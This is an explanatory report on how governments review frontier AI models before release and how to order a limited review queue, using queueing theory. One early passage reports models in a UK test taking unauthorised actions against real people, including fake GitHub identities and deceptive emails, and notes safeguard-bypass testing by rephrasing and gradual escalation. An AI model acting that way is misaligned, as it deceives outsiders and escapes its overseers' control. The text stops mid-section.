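# Prioritising pre-deployment safety reviews of AI models when review capacity is limited

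## Pre-deployment reviews and the bodies that carry them out

A pre-deployment review is an examination of an AI model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards that a government body carries out or commissions before the model is released. These reviews cover frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Only a few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The United Kingdom and the United States both announced government testing bodies in November 2023, and developers have mostly submitted their models to these bodies under voluntary agreements.

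Each review requires specialists who are hard for governments to hire and who can work on only a few models at a time. When more models arrive than they can review, some developers have to wait.

### What a review examines

Hacking ability currently gets the most attention. To test it, reviewers typically give the model a computer with ordinary security tools, point it at a practice network and record whether it finds a flaw in the software, writes code that exploits the flaw, and moves on from the first machine to the next. Defenders want the same skill. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic gave its model Mythos to selected partners so that they could harden their systems before the technology became widely available. Releasing a model to a small set of chosen users before everyone else is called trusted-partner access,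 and the American timetable for reviews depends on it.

For chemical and biological weapons, reviewers try to measure "uplift", which is how much more a person can do with the model than with their existing knowledge. One recent test, DualChem, has 600 chemistry questions and was built by the data company Scale AI with the US testing centre. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, earlier tests used openly harmful requests, whereas DualChem consists of realistic questions that could have an innocent or harmful purpose, such as how to synthesise a given substance. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models, which answered correctly about half the time. The best model scored about 67%. Even when a model recognised a question as dual-use, it usually answered anyway. Accuracy is only a proxy for danger, since a correct written answer does not show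 that a novice could carry out the synthesis in a laboratory. Biological tests take the same approach but cover laboratory protocols and pathogens instead of synthesis routes.

Reviewers also test for loss of control, in which a model acts outside its instructions, evades oversight or pursues a goal its operators did not set. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, encountered this in July 2026 while running cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The models created fake identities on the code-hosting site GitHub, tried to win the trust of real software maintainers, and sent deceptive emails. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the institute traced the 19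 actions to a few connected behaviours, and that it had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off key safety filters. The count therefore does not show how often the released products would misbehave. A reviewer would worry more that the researchers still do not fully understand why the models left the test environment for real targets.

Reviewers also test a model's safeguards, which are the training that makes it refuse some requests and the classifiers (separate programs) that screen its inputs and outputs. They try to get past these safeguards by rephrasing requests, inventing contexts, and building up gradually to a forbidden question over a long conversation.

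### What reviewers need

Reviewers need different versions of a model to test its capabilities and its safeguards. A model that refuses to discuss nerve agents reveals little about what it knows, so reviewers want a version with the refusals removed to test capabilities. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reports in its May 2026 release, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards for this reason. To test the safeguards, reviewers need the version that customers will get. A thorough review therefore requires two examinations, which increases the review effort (the working time that one application takes from the team).

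Qualified reviewers are scarce. A reviewer of biological risk must know biology and how to draw knowledge out of a language model, and must also hold a security clearance if the test material is secret. The US centre borrows some of this expertise. NIST describes an interagency group, the TRAINS Taskforce, through which evaluators from across government can take part, and agreements that allow testing in classified environments. Borrowed experts have other jobs, so each adds less capacity than a full-time reviewer would.

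To get results it can trust, a government also has to write its own test questions and keep them private. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they do well on questions they have in effect already seen.

Secure computing is the remaining constraint, and it became more pressing after July. UK AISI is now building new network controls and real-time monitoring to catch behaviour like the 19 actions sooner. A model without its safeguards is more dangerous than the version that will be released, and the reviewing body must prevent it from escaping or being stolen. An agency that can safely hold only two such models cannot start reviewing a third, even if an analyst is free.

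### What the result can do

At a minimum, a review produces advice. The reviewers tell the developer what they found, and the developer fixes the model, strengthens the filters or makes no changes.

A review can also delay a release, even if the reviewers have no legal power. If a developer has agreed to hand over a model some weeks before launch, and customers or officials expect it to keep the agreement, the developer will hold the launch for the review. Because the examination itself causes the delay, it affects safe and unsafe models alike.

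Blocking a release requires either a law that lets an official forbid it or pressure so strong that the developer treats a request as an order. The United States has no such law for frontier models in general, though bills before Congress would create one.

### The United States

The American body is a small unit of NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It tests models under agreements with five developers. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in August 2024 and have since renegotiated them. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026.

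By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that remained unreleased. That is about two a month, counting from the first agreements. The total may include work other than pre-deployment reviews, because the agreements also cover assessment after release and other research, and NIST does not break it down. Anyone planning a queue would first want to know how many full reviews the centre can finish in a month, but that figure is not public.

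On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and to design a voluntary framework for developers. The process includes a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides which models cross it. Through the framework, developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it, and help to choose the trusted partners who get it early. The threshold is based only on cyber capabilities, so a model with alarming biological or chemical capabilities but mediocre cyber capabilities would not be covered, whatever CAISI might find out about it under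 its own agreements.

Under the executive order, government access to models runs for up to 30 days before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". Much of the coverage got this wrong. CBS News, for example, wrote of access for up to 30 days "before release", in an account of sharing models before the public gets them. The law firm Latham & Watkins noted the correct timing in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, and also that the order doesn't define "trusted partners".

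Suppose that a developer plans to launch a model publicly on 1 May and give it to trusted partners 30 days earlier, on 1 April, and that the government takes its full 30 days. The press's reading means that the government also gets the model on 1 April. The order's wording means that the government must have it by 2 March, 30 days before the partners do. The order sets no length for the partner stage, so there is no fixed limit on the time between hand-over to the government and public launch.

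The 30-day period was a compromise. An earlier draft of the order, from May, allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The period sets how long a developer makes its model available for review, but the order does not require the government to finish within that time. If three developers hand over models in the same week and the reviewers can work on only one, the 30 days still run for all three.

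Trump also specified that nothing in the relevant section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Under a later clause, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a developer who thought the reviewers had unfairly put a rival first could not use the order to sue.

The administration finished the framework on schedule at the start of August, briefed companies on it on 4 August and chose not to publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out that the order classifies the benchmarking process and the threshold but not the framework. A White House official told the outlet that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". CBS News reported that, as of 10 September, the text was still private and companies had no duty to disclose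 their results or even that they had taken part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that his company submitted GPT-6 Astra.

Public information about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people at or near the briefings, so it deserves some caution. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), several of them say that the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but that it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Various officials carry out the reviews, with no single office in charge. During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and the developer's employees have only limited access to it. If that is right, a developer under review loses much of the use of its own best model while it waits, so it has a strong reason to want an early review. The limited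 access would also reduce the risk from models that companies use internally before anyone outside has checked them.

Officials reportedly asked for models as close to launch-ready as possible. This makes sense for accuracy, because test results from an early version may not hold for the finished one. But it makes scheduling harder, because every application now arrives in the last weeks before a planned launch, when a delay hurts the developer most and reviewers have the least freedom to reschedule work.

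Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, fall outside the framework. Excluding them reduces the number of models to review, but also leaves out those that, in Nolan's judgement, worry Washington most, the open releases from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. American companies that publish weights do not know whether they could submit a model, and some fear that customers will move to closed products that appear to have government approval. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* predicted that firms outside the briefing would have to decide whether to opt in to terms they had not seen. A small developer may therefore not know whether it can join the review queue, let alone what place it would get.

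Pre-deployment reviews are still voluntary in law. In August, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". In December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), on the opposite side of the argument, wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill to license advanced models would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Neither remark proves that a developer could not refuse a review. But observers who disagree about whether licensing is a good idea agree that something like it is happening. For the ordering of reviews, that matters more than their legal status, because a developer who feels unable to release without a review bears the full burden of waiting for one.

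### Money, staff and the changes of autumn 2026

CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the roughly $80 million budget of its British counterpart, UK AISI, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a November Associated Press report carried by ABC News. If one evaluator costs $250,000 a year with overheads, the American budget would pay for 40 people and the British one for 320, with nothing left for computing. The true headcounts will differ because both bodies also spend heavily on things other than staff, but a gap of that size determines how many models a team can examine at once.

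Larger American funding figures can overstate what the centre has to spend. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June the House Science Committee advanced a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte that would establish the centre in law and authorise funding for it. An authorisation permits Congress to spend up to a set amount, but the centre cannot use that money to hire staff until Congress passes a separate appropriation.

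The centre's problems go beyond money. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since. Staff have left. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular systems, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. OpenAI, whose models it tests, has urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The centre's officials now report informally to a White House office, and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays an account in The Information of a plan to move three senior officials there outright. A team that is losing people and has no permanent director will complete fewer reviews than its budget would allow.

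Trump also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October to coordinate federal AI policy, and by mid-October it had started work under a 120-day deadline and told developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Its vice chair, Scott Kupor, said that the group was considering how the government could check companies' safety claims itself, and that he was unwilling to "sit around and wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work" (MeriTalk, *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*).

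The concrete steps so far rely on private auditors. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report, companies that signed a voluntary accord with Trump in September are to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and an independent committee that will judge their compliance is to meet by 31 January 2027. The auditors might reduce the workload of the government's reviewers, but they might equally compete with them for the same few experts.

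Congress could make larger changes. Hashim and colleagues describe three bills, each of which would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department to run an evaluation regime and give the government power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal as well as external use. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, and like MONITOR it would leave the testing to independent verification organisations. The choice of tester directly affects the queue, because SAFE would give all the testing to government staff, while the other two would spread it over as many private bodies as qualify. Most of SAFE's provisions would take 18 months to come into force, so none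 of this is likely to reduce or increase reviewers' workload in early 2027.

### Britain, the European Union and China

UK AISI has the funding to review models but no power to license them. Developers give it access voluntarily, and it can publish what it finds, but British law does not require them to wait for its findings before releasing a model. It still has to ration its time. If it cannot review a model before launch, the developer may release it anyway, and the public loses that check.

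The European Union's AI Act has the European Commission supervise developers of the most capable general-purpose models, but does not require them to get approval before release. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this category if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, so it may well learn of a model before release. They must also test their models and reduce the serious risks they find. The Commission can demand documents and access, evaluate a model itself and, where the risk warrants it, require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These powers apply from August 2026.

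China's system is closer to an approval queue. Under its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a service that can shape opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm. Although this is formally a filing requirement, in practice companies wait to launch such services until the Cyberspace Administration of China has accepted the registration. But the examiners look mainly for content that the authorities forbid, and the requirement covers only services offered to the public in China, so it does not apply to models that a company uses only in-house. The Measures also contain no rule about which applications officials should review first.

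That leaves the United States as the place where developers of frontier models in practice queue for a review of dangerous capabilities. The June 2026 order establishes who decides which models are covered and how long the government may hold them, but it has no rule for which to review first. Neither Axios nor Nolan reports such a rule in the unpublished framework. When two models arrive together, someone still has to decide which one the cyber specialists examine first. More money would make that choice less frequent, but hiring an evaluator and obtaining a security clearance takes months, and the models are already there.

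## How waiting times form and how to order a queue

A developer's wait depends on how often applications arrive, how much of the reviewers' time each one takes, and the order in which they review the models. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives exact answers for simple cases. The waits below come from such cases, so they illustrate how a queue behaves and do not forecast any agency's waits.

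### Arrival rate, review effort and utilisation

The arrival rate is the average number of applications that come in each month. Multiplying it by the review effort per application gives utilisation, the share of the reviewers' available time that incoming applications take up. If 0.8 applications arrive per month and each takes the team a month, utilisation is 80%.

A queue can form even when a team has a fifth of its time to spare. None would form if applications arrived at even intervals and each review took exactly a month, but in practice two models arrive in the same week or one review takes three months. The team can clear the queue only with its spare time, which shrinks as utilisation rises, and it cannot save idle weeks from a quiet period for later.

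The standard textbook case has one team, random arrivals (an application is equally likely to come in any week, whatever happened the week before) and "exponential" review times, meaning that many reviews are short and a few are very long. If the average review takes S months and utilisation is ρ, the mean wait before a review starts is

W = S × ρ / (1 − ρ)

With one-month reviews, the mean wait is 1 month at 50% utilisation, 4 months at 80%, 9 months at 90% and 19 months at 95%. One extra application every ten months is enough to raise utilisation from 80% to 90% and more than double the mean wait. Waits also vary widely. At 80%, one applicant in five starts immediately, while about one in nine waits more than ten months.

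These waits scale with the length of a review. A team that takes a week per model would have a mean wait of four weeks at 80% utilisation. Even then, waiting and review would take an average of 35 days, longer than the 30 days of government access in the American executive order.

Uneven review times cause half of the wait in this example. If every review took exactly a month, the mean wait at 80% utilisation would be 2 months instead of 4. An agency could therefore shorten its queue without hiring anyone by using a standard set of tests with a fixed length. Some reviews would still need to run longer, since a reviewer who finds something alarming in the last week should keep investigating.

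### Launches come in bunches

Assuming random arrivals is optimistic for AI models, because developers tend to launch close together. For example, Mehr News' *مدلهای جدید هوش مصنوعی از راه رسیدند* (2026), an Iranian news report, dates Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 to 1 September 2026, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash to 2 September and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to 3 September. The CODEW's *Four AI Models in 72 Hours* (2026), a post on a small blog, adds Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 to the same three days.

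The next burst came on 22 September, when Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna about 90 minutes later, according to *'Me acorde quando setembro acabar'* (2026), a review of the month in the Brazilian magazine Exame. *Last Week in AI #345* (2026) links to coverage of Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September and GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September. These launches bring the total to ten models from four companies. Eight came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which matches Exame's total for the two. The US testing centre had earlier completed about two evaluations a month, so ten full reviews would have taken about five months at that pace.

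November was similar. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), which takes its dates from the companies' announcements, lists eight launches by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba between 9 and 18 November.

Launches are only a rough guide to applications for review. Some of these models are cheap versions that may not need a full review, and Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards, so one capability examination might cover both. OpenAI presumably had Sol and Luna ready before Anthropic's announcement, which suggests that developers sometimes hold finished models until a good time to launch. Hand-over dates could therefore be more spread out than launch dates.

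Still, even modest bunching lengthens waits considerably. If the same 0.8 applications a month arrive in groups of three at random times, utilisation remains 80%, but the mean wait rises from 4 months to 9, the same as if the team had been 90% busy with single arrivals. An agency that plans its staffing from a yearly total of applications will underestimate its queue.

### What expediting does to other applicants

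Expediting an application means reviewing it before others that arrived earlier. Alan Cobham calculated how this affects everyone's wait in *Priority Assignment in Waiting Line Problems* (1954), using the example of urgent and routine messages on a crowded communication channel. In his system, the team finishes its current review, then takes the oldest expedited application. It takes ordinary applications only when no expedited ones are waiting.

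Virtamo derives the formula in a few steps in the lecture notes *Priority queues*. Let R be the average time left on the current review when a new application arrives, counting zero if the team is free. Suppose the team is busy 80% of the time and review times are exponentially distributed with a mean of one month. R is then 0.8 months, because an exponential review has on average a full month left however long it has been running.

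An expedited applicant waits for R and then for the expedited applications already in the queue. The average number of those is their arrival rate times their mean wait (a result called Little's law), so the work they represent is ρ₁W₁, where ρ₁ is the share of the team's time that expedited applications take up. This gives W₁ = R + ρ₁W₁, or

W₁ = R / (1 − ρ₁)

An ordinary applicant waits for R, for everyone already in the queue, and also for any expedited applications that arrive in the meantime. Adding these up gives W₂ = R + ρ₁W₁ + ρ₂W₂ + ρ₁W₂, where ρ₂ is the ordinary applications' share of the team's time, and so

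W₂ = R / ((1 − ρ₁)(1 − ρ))

The table shows the mean waits in months at 80% utilisation, with one-month reviews in both classes.

| Share of applications expedited | Expedited wait | Ordinary wait | Average over all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 10% | 0.87 | 4.35 | 4.00 |
| 20% | 0.95 | 4.76 | 4.00 |
| 40% | 1.18 | 5.88 | 4.00 |
| 60% | 1.54 | 7.69 | 4.00 |
| 80% | 2.22 | 11.11 | 4.00 |

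Expediting a fifth of the applications gets them reviewed about three months sooner and delays each of the others by about three weeks. Expediting 60% nearly doubles the wait for the rest. The average wait stays at 4 months in both cases, so expediting only shifts delay from some applicants to others.

Ordinary applicants also bear most of the added delay when an agency falls behind. If a fifth of applications are expedited and utilisation rises to 90%, the expedited wait increases only from 0.95 to 1.10 months, while the ordinary wait increases from 4.76 to 10.98 months. An agency that measured only its expedited waits would hardly notice that it was falling behind.

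The formula doesn't work if more work comes in than the team can do, as Cobham acknowledged in a correction, *Priority Assignment* (1955). Suppose expedited applications would take 50% of the team's time and ordinary ones 60%. The formula then gives a wait of minus 22 months for ordinary applications. In reality, the ordinary queue keeps growing by about one application every ten months, while expedited applicants still wait only 2 months on average.

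Expediting is useful because delay causes greater losses for some applications than for others. Suppose that each month of delay causes a loss of 5 units for one application in five, the urgent ones, and 1 unit for each of the rest. In arrival order, the average loss is 7.2 units per application. Expediting only the urgent fifth reduces it to 4.8. If the agency is lax and expedites 60% of applications, with two non-urgent ones for every urgent one, the average loss is 5.2. In this example, a lax test still provides most of the benefit, and the harm falls mainly on the 40% who remain in the ordinary queue and now wait almost eight months.

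### The conservation law

The constant average in the table is a special case of a more general result. Kleinrock (1965), in *A conservation law for a wide class of queueing disciplines*, proved that if you multiply each class's mean wait by that class's share of the team's time and add up the results, the total is the same for every ordering rule in a large family:

ρ₁W₁ + ρ₂W₂ + … = ρR / (1 − ρ)

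*On Kleinrock's Theorem* (1982), by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, gives a very short proof that if each application's waiting time is multiplied by the length of its review, the total is the same in any order. When two applications reviewed one after the other swap places, the one that moves back waits longer by the length of the other's review, and the one that moves forward waits less by the review length of the one that moved back. Multiplied by each application's own review length, both changes equal the product of the two lengths, one positive and one negative, so they cancel. Since swaps of neighbours can turn any order into any other, the total never changes.

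Kleinrock's law fixes a weighted total of the waiting times. This fixes the plain average only if all classes have the same mean review effort; otherwise, the order changes the average. Suppose that half of the applications need 0.5 months of review on average and the other half need 1.5 months, with exponential review times and 80% utilisation as before. The mean wait is 5 months in arrival order, 3.75 months if short reviews get priority, and 7.5 months if long ones do. The weighted total is 4.0 in all three cases.

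*Some parametrized dynamic priority policies for 2-class M/G/1 queues* (2018) explains that, with two classes of application, all the pairs of mean waits an agency can achieve lie on a straight line between strict priority for one class and strict priority for the other. In the example with 20% of applications urgent, strict priority for urgent applications gives mean waits of 0.95 months for urgent applications and 4.76 months for ordinary ones. Strict priority for ordinary applications gives mean waits of 11.11 months for urgent applications and 2.22 months for ordinary ones. Anywhere on the line, shortening the mean urgent wait by four months lengthens the mean ordinary wait by one month, because there are four ordinary applications for every urgent one.

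Dijkstra lists three conditions for the law: no reviewer must be idle while an application waits, the order of reviews must not affect when applications arrive or how long their reviews take, and reviewers must not interrupt a review once they have started it.

An AI testing body would often break the first condition, because a team may have to stop when a developer has not answered a question or has sent a version that does not run. Switching to an application that is ready is then a gain, since the team uses time it would otherwise lose. The second condition may also fail. Developers who know the ordering rule can change when they apply, and a developer that keeps improving its model while it waits may create new work for the reviewers.

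Bunched arrivals are less of a problem for Kleinrock's conservation law. Kleinrock assumed random arrivals, but *An Alternative Proof of a Conservation Law for the Queue G/G/1* extended the result to more general conditions. *Mean Waiting Times in Discrete-Time Priority Queues with Geometrically Distributed Idle Periods* (2026) gives a version for streams that alternate between busy and quiet spells. Bunching increases the total that the law holds fixed, but reordering the queue still cannot reduce it.

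### Four rules for three applications

To see how ordering rules differ, suppose one team has just become free and three applications are waiting. They arrived at almost the same time, in the order C, A, B. Each has a delay cost, the loss caused by one more week of waiting. Whose losses to include is a separate question, and the costs here are given.

- A needs 8 weeks of review and costs 16 units a week.
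- B needs 2 weeks and costs 6 a week.
- C needs 4 weeks and costs 4 a week.

Costs accrue until a review is finished. In arrival order, C finishes in week 4, A in week 12 and B in week 14, so the total cost is 4 × 4 + 12 × 16 + 14 × 6 = 292.

| Rule | Order | A finishes | B finishes | C finishes | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First come, first served | C, A, B | week 12 | week 14 | week 4 | 292 |
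| Shortest review first | B, C, A | week 14 | week 2 | week 6 | 260 |
| Highest delay cost first | A, B, C | week 8 | week 10 | week 14 | 244 |
| Delay cost divided by review effort | B, A, C | week 10 | week 2 | week 14 | 228 |

In each total, 156 units are unavoidable because the reviews themselves take time. Waiting for other reviews to finish adds 136 units in arrival order and 72 under the best rule, so using the best rule nearly halves the part an agency can control.

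**First come, first served** requires no estimate of how harmful a delay would be or how much work a review will take, and it avoids arguments about whose model matters more. It makes sense if delay is about equally harmful for everyone. It can also work well when reviewers cannot tell in advance how long a review will take. *An extremal property of the FIFO discipline* shows that, among rules that cannot use a review's length before it ends, arrival order gives the shortest average time in the system if a review under way has, on average, no more time left than a new one would need. A fixed set of tests meets this condition because each completed test leaves less to do.

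The same paper shows that arrival order is the worst of these rules in the opposite case, where the longer a review has run, the longer it can be expected to continue. This pattern is plausible for AI models, because most reviews might find little and end quickly while a few turn up strange behaviour that takes months to understand. The agency would then do better to let other models go ahead of a long review, provided that it can pause the review without losing the work.

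**Shortest first** gives the lowest average time to completion, 7.3 weeks in the example against 10 in arrival order. Virtamo compares it to letting someone with a single page go ahead at the copying machine. *Machine Repair as a Priority Waiting-Line Problem* applied Cobham's formula to this rule for a repair shop. The rule can work with crude estimates of length. *Scheduling with Service-Time Information* (2021) proves that sorting jobs into just two classes, short and long, makes the queue grow more slowly as the system approaches full use, though the proof assumes that short jobs can interrupt long ones.

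Shortest first ignores how much each delay matters. It puts A last in the example, although delaying A matters by far the most. In an AI queue, it would also tend to put the most capable new models, which probably take longest to examine, behind minor variants of older ones.

**Highest delay cost first** corrects this but ignores how long each review takes. Under this rule, B waits 8 weeks for A, at a delay cost of 48 units. Reviewing B first would make A wait 2 weeks, at a delay cost of 32 units. If all reviews take about the same time, the rule works well and is easier to explain than a ratio.

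Under the rule W. E. Smith published in 1956, the team reviews models in descending order of **delay cost divided by review effort**. The ratios are 3 for B, 2 for A and 1 for C, so B goes first, then A, then C. A swap argument like Dijkstra's shows why no other order can do better. Putting B ahead of A adds A's weekly cost times B's effort and saves B's weekly cost times A's effort, and the saving is larger exactly when B has the higher ratio. Any order that breaks the rule has at least one pair of neighbours where swapping them would reduce the total delay cost.

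The rule is also called the "c-mu rule", where c is the delay cost per week and mu is the number of reviews the team could finish per week. Van Mieghem (1995) traces its history in *Dynamic Scheduling with Convex Delay Costs*. Smith considered jobs that are all present at the start, and Cox and Smith seem to have been the first to prove the rule for jobs that keep arriving at random. In that setting, the team compares the ratios again each time it finishes a review.

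The ratio doesn't require very precise numbers. With B and C as given, A belongs between them as long as its weekly delay cost is from 8 to 24. An official who knew only that the cost was between 10 and 20 would still get the order right. Precision matters when two ratios are close, but then reviewing the two models in the wrong order does little harm.

Smith's proof relies on strong assumptions, which *Minimization of Time-Varying Costs in Single-Machine Scheduling* lists as one machine, known processing times, no interruptions and no idle time. The textbook *Elements of Scheduling* (2020) has a chapter on the rule and its extensions, including cases where one job has to come before another. An agency would face such a case if it had to examine a base model before it could understand the products built on it.

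### Delay costs that grow with waiting

The ratio rule treats every week of delay as equally harmful, but the tenth week often does more harm than the first, for example because a promised delivery date has passed. Van Mieghem notes that factory managers commonly break their own priority rules to rush through orders that have waited too long, and takes this as evidence that delay becomes more harmful the longer it lasts.

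Van Mieghem's generalised c-mu rule still divides the cost of delay by the review effort, but it updates that cost as applications wait. Whenever the team becomes free, it takes the oldest application in each class, works out what another week of delay would cost, divides that by the review effort and reviews the application with the highest result. Suppose that all reviews take four weeks, urgent applications cost a steady 10 units a week, and an ordinary application costs 1 unit a week at first and 1 more for every week it has waited. The ordinary application draws level with the urgent ones after nine weeks and then moves ahead of them. Within a class, the team works in arrival order, which Van Mieghem shows is best when costs grow with waiting and reviewers cannot tell the applications' review times apart in advance.

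He proves that the rule comes close to the lowest possible total cost when the system is near full capacity. The proof does not require arrivals to be steady or random, so it still holds when launches are bunched. But it assumes that waits are long compared with a single review, which is doubtful for an agency with three models in its queue and two months of work on each.

The rule can go wrong in a queue as short as the one in the example above. Suppose C has a contract deadline, so its delay costs 4 units a week for the first ten weeks and 20 a week after that. The team reviews B first and is free in week 2. C's delay still costs only 4 a week then, a ratio of 1 against A's 2, so the team reviews A next. C finishes in week 14, four weeks past its deadline, and the total cost is 292, compared with 260 if the team had taken C before A. The rule uses only the current cost of delay, and Van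 Mieghem describes it as "myopic or greedy". When there are few applications and reviews are long, officials should work out the cost of each possible order, which for three applications means comparing six totals.

Researchers are still trying to improve on the generalized c-mu rule. *Dynamic scheduling with convex delay costs revisited* revisits the problem with several servers, and Li, Gurushankar and colleagues describe it as still challenging in *Improving Upon the generalized c-mu rule*.

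A simpler way to protect those who have waited long is to let priority accumulate. Suppose that an urgent application earns 5 points for each week it waits and an ordinary one earns 1, and the team always takes the application with the most points. An ordinary application that has waited ten weeks then ties with an urgent one that has waited two. The effect on waits is easy to calculate for the earlier case, with 80% utilisation and a fifth of applications urgent. An urgent application can overtake an ordinary one only if it arrives during the first four-fifths of the ordinary one's wait, since later arrivals cannot catch up in points. The ordinary wait is therefore the 4 months of work that the applicant finds on arrival, plus four-fifths of the delay that unlimited overtaking would add:

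W₂ = 4 + 0.8 × 0.16 × W₂

That gives an ordinary wait of 4.59 months. By the conservation law, the urgent wait must then be 1.65 months. Under strict priority, ordinary applicants waited 4.76 months and urgent ones 0.95, so urgent applicants wait about three weeks longer under this rule and ordinary ones about five days less. The average benefit to ordinary applicants is modest. The main attraction is that no one can be overtaken indefinitely. A fixed maximum wait would also achieve this, but more crudely.

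### Unknown lengths, interruptions and separate teams

All the rules that use review effort rely on an estimate of it, because nobody knows in advance what a review will find. Averages for each type of model are enough for a long stream of applications, but in a short queue a single bad estimate matters. If B had turned out to need 9 weeks instead of 2, the total for the order B, A, C would have been 410 units, against 302 for the best order, A, C, B. An agency has few past reviews on which to base its estimates, and a developer that supplies its own has a reason to make it low.

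Interrupting a review is another way to help urgent applicants. Virtamo gives formulas for this case, assuming the team can later resume exactly where it stopped. With 80% utilisation and a fifth of applications urgent, interruption cuts an urgent applicant's mean wait from 0.95 months to 0.19. Ordinary applications take only about 0.19 months longer on average from arrival to completion.

Reviewers of AI models usually can't resume an interrupted review without losing work. They may have to clear one model out of a secure computing environment to make room for another, and the developer may have produced a new version by the time they come back. In this example, an urgent application would interrupt an ordinary review about once every ten months. If each interruption wasted two weeks of work, utilisation would rise from 80% to about 85%, and the mean wait under the standard formula would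 rise from 4 months to 5.7. Interruptions would then make the average applicant worse off, so an agency should reserve them for real emergencies.

If interrupting a review is impractical, it can be better to keep a team idle on purpose. Suppose that A is the only application waiting, and the agency knows that in one week it will receive an urgent model, D, which needs 2 weeks of review and costs 40 units a week. If the team starts A at once, D waits seven weeks and the total cost is 488. If the team waits a week, reviews D and then reviews A, the total is 256. Interrupting A for D and resuming it without losing any work would cost only slightly less, at 240. Waiting only works with reliable notice of upcoming applications. Governments could ask developers for that notice, which would help them more than a better formula for ordering the queue.

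The largest difference between these models and a real agency is that an agency has several specialist teams. Even the conservation law fails with two servers. In Dijkstra's counterexample, three jobs arrive together, two needing one unit of time and one needing two. The weighted total of waits is 2 if the two short jobs go first, but 1 if one short job and the long one go first. Virtamo notes that the priority formula doesn't easily extend to several servers either, except when all classes have exponential service times with the same mean, a case Cobham had covered.

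Van Mieghem's rule extends to several teams if they are interchangeable, because near full capacity they behave like one fast team. Interchangeable teams also have much shorter waits. If two teams are each 90% busy with one-month reviews, the mean wait is 4.3 months when either team can take any model, compared with 9 months when each has its own queue. But an expert on pathogens can't take over a test of hacking skills, so review teams can't get most of this benefit.

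When reviews need separate specialist teams, the ratio rule can give the wrong order even if every number is right. Suppose that model P needs 4 weeks from the cyber team, and each week until its review finishes causes a loss of 5 units. Model Q needs 2 weeks from the cyber team and 6 from the biologists, who can work at the same time, and its loss is 6 units a week. A cyber team that applied the ratio rule to its own work would start with Q, whose ratio is 3 against P's 1.25. Both reviews would then finish in week 6, for a total loss of 66 units. If the cyber team started with P, P would finish in week 4 and Q would still finish in week 6, because the biologists need six weeks in either case. The total loss would be 56 units. Someone therefore has to see all the teams' workloads together before deciding the order, and the American framework reportedly has no single office that could do so.

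## What happens when a review is not finished in time

The American executive order does not require the government to finish a review within its 30 days of access, and a busy team would often take longer. A review system therefore needs a rule for whether a developer may release a model if its review is unfinished at the deadline.

### The four defaults

Suppose that a developer hands over a model on 1 March, the time limit is 30 days, and the reviewers finish on 20 April.

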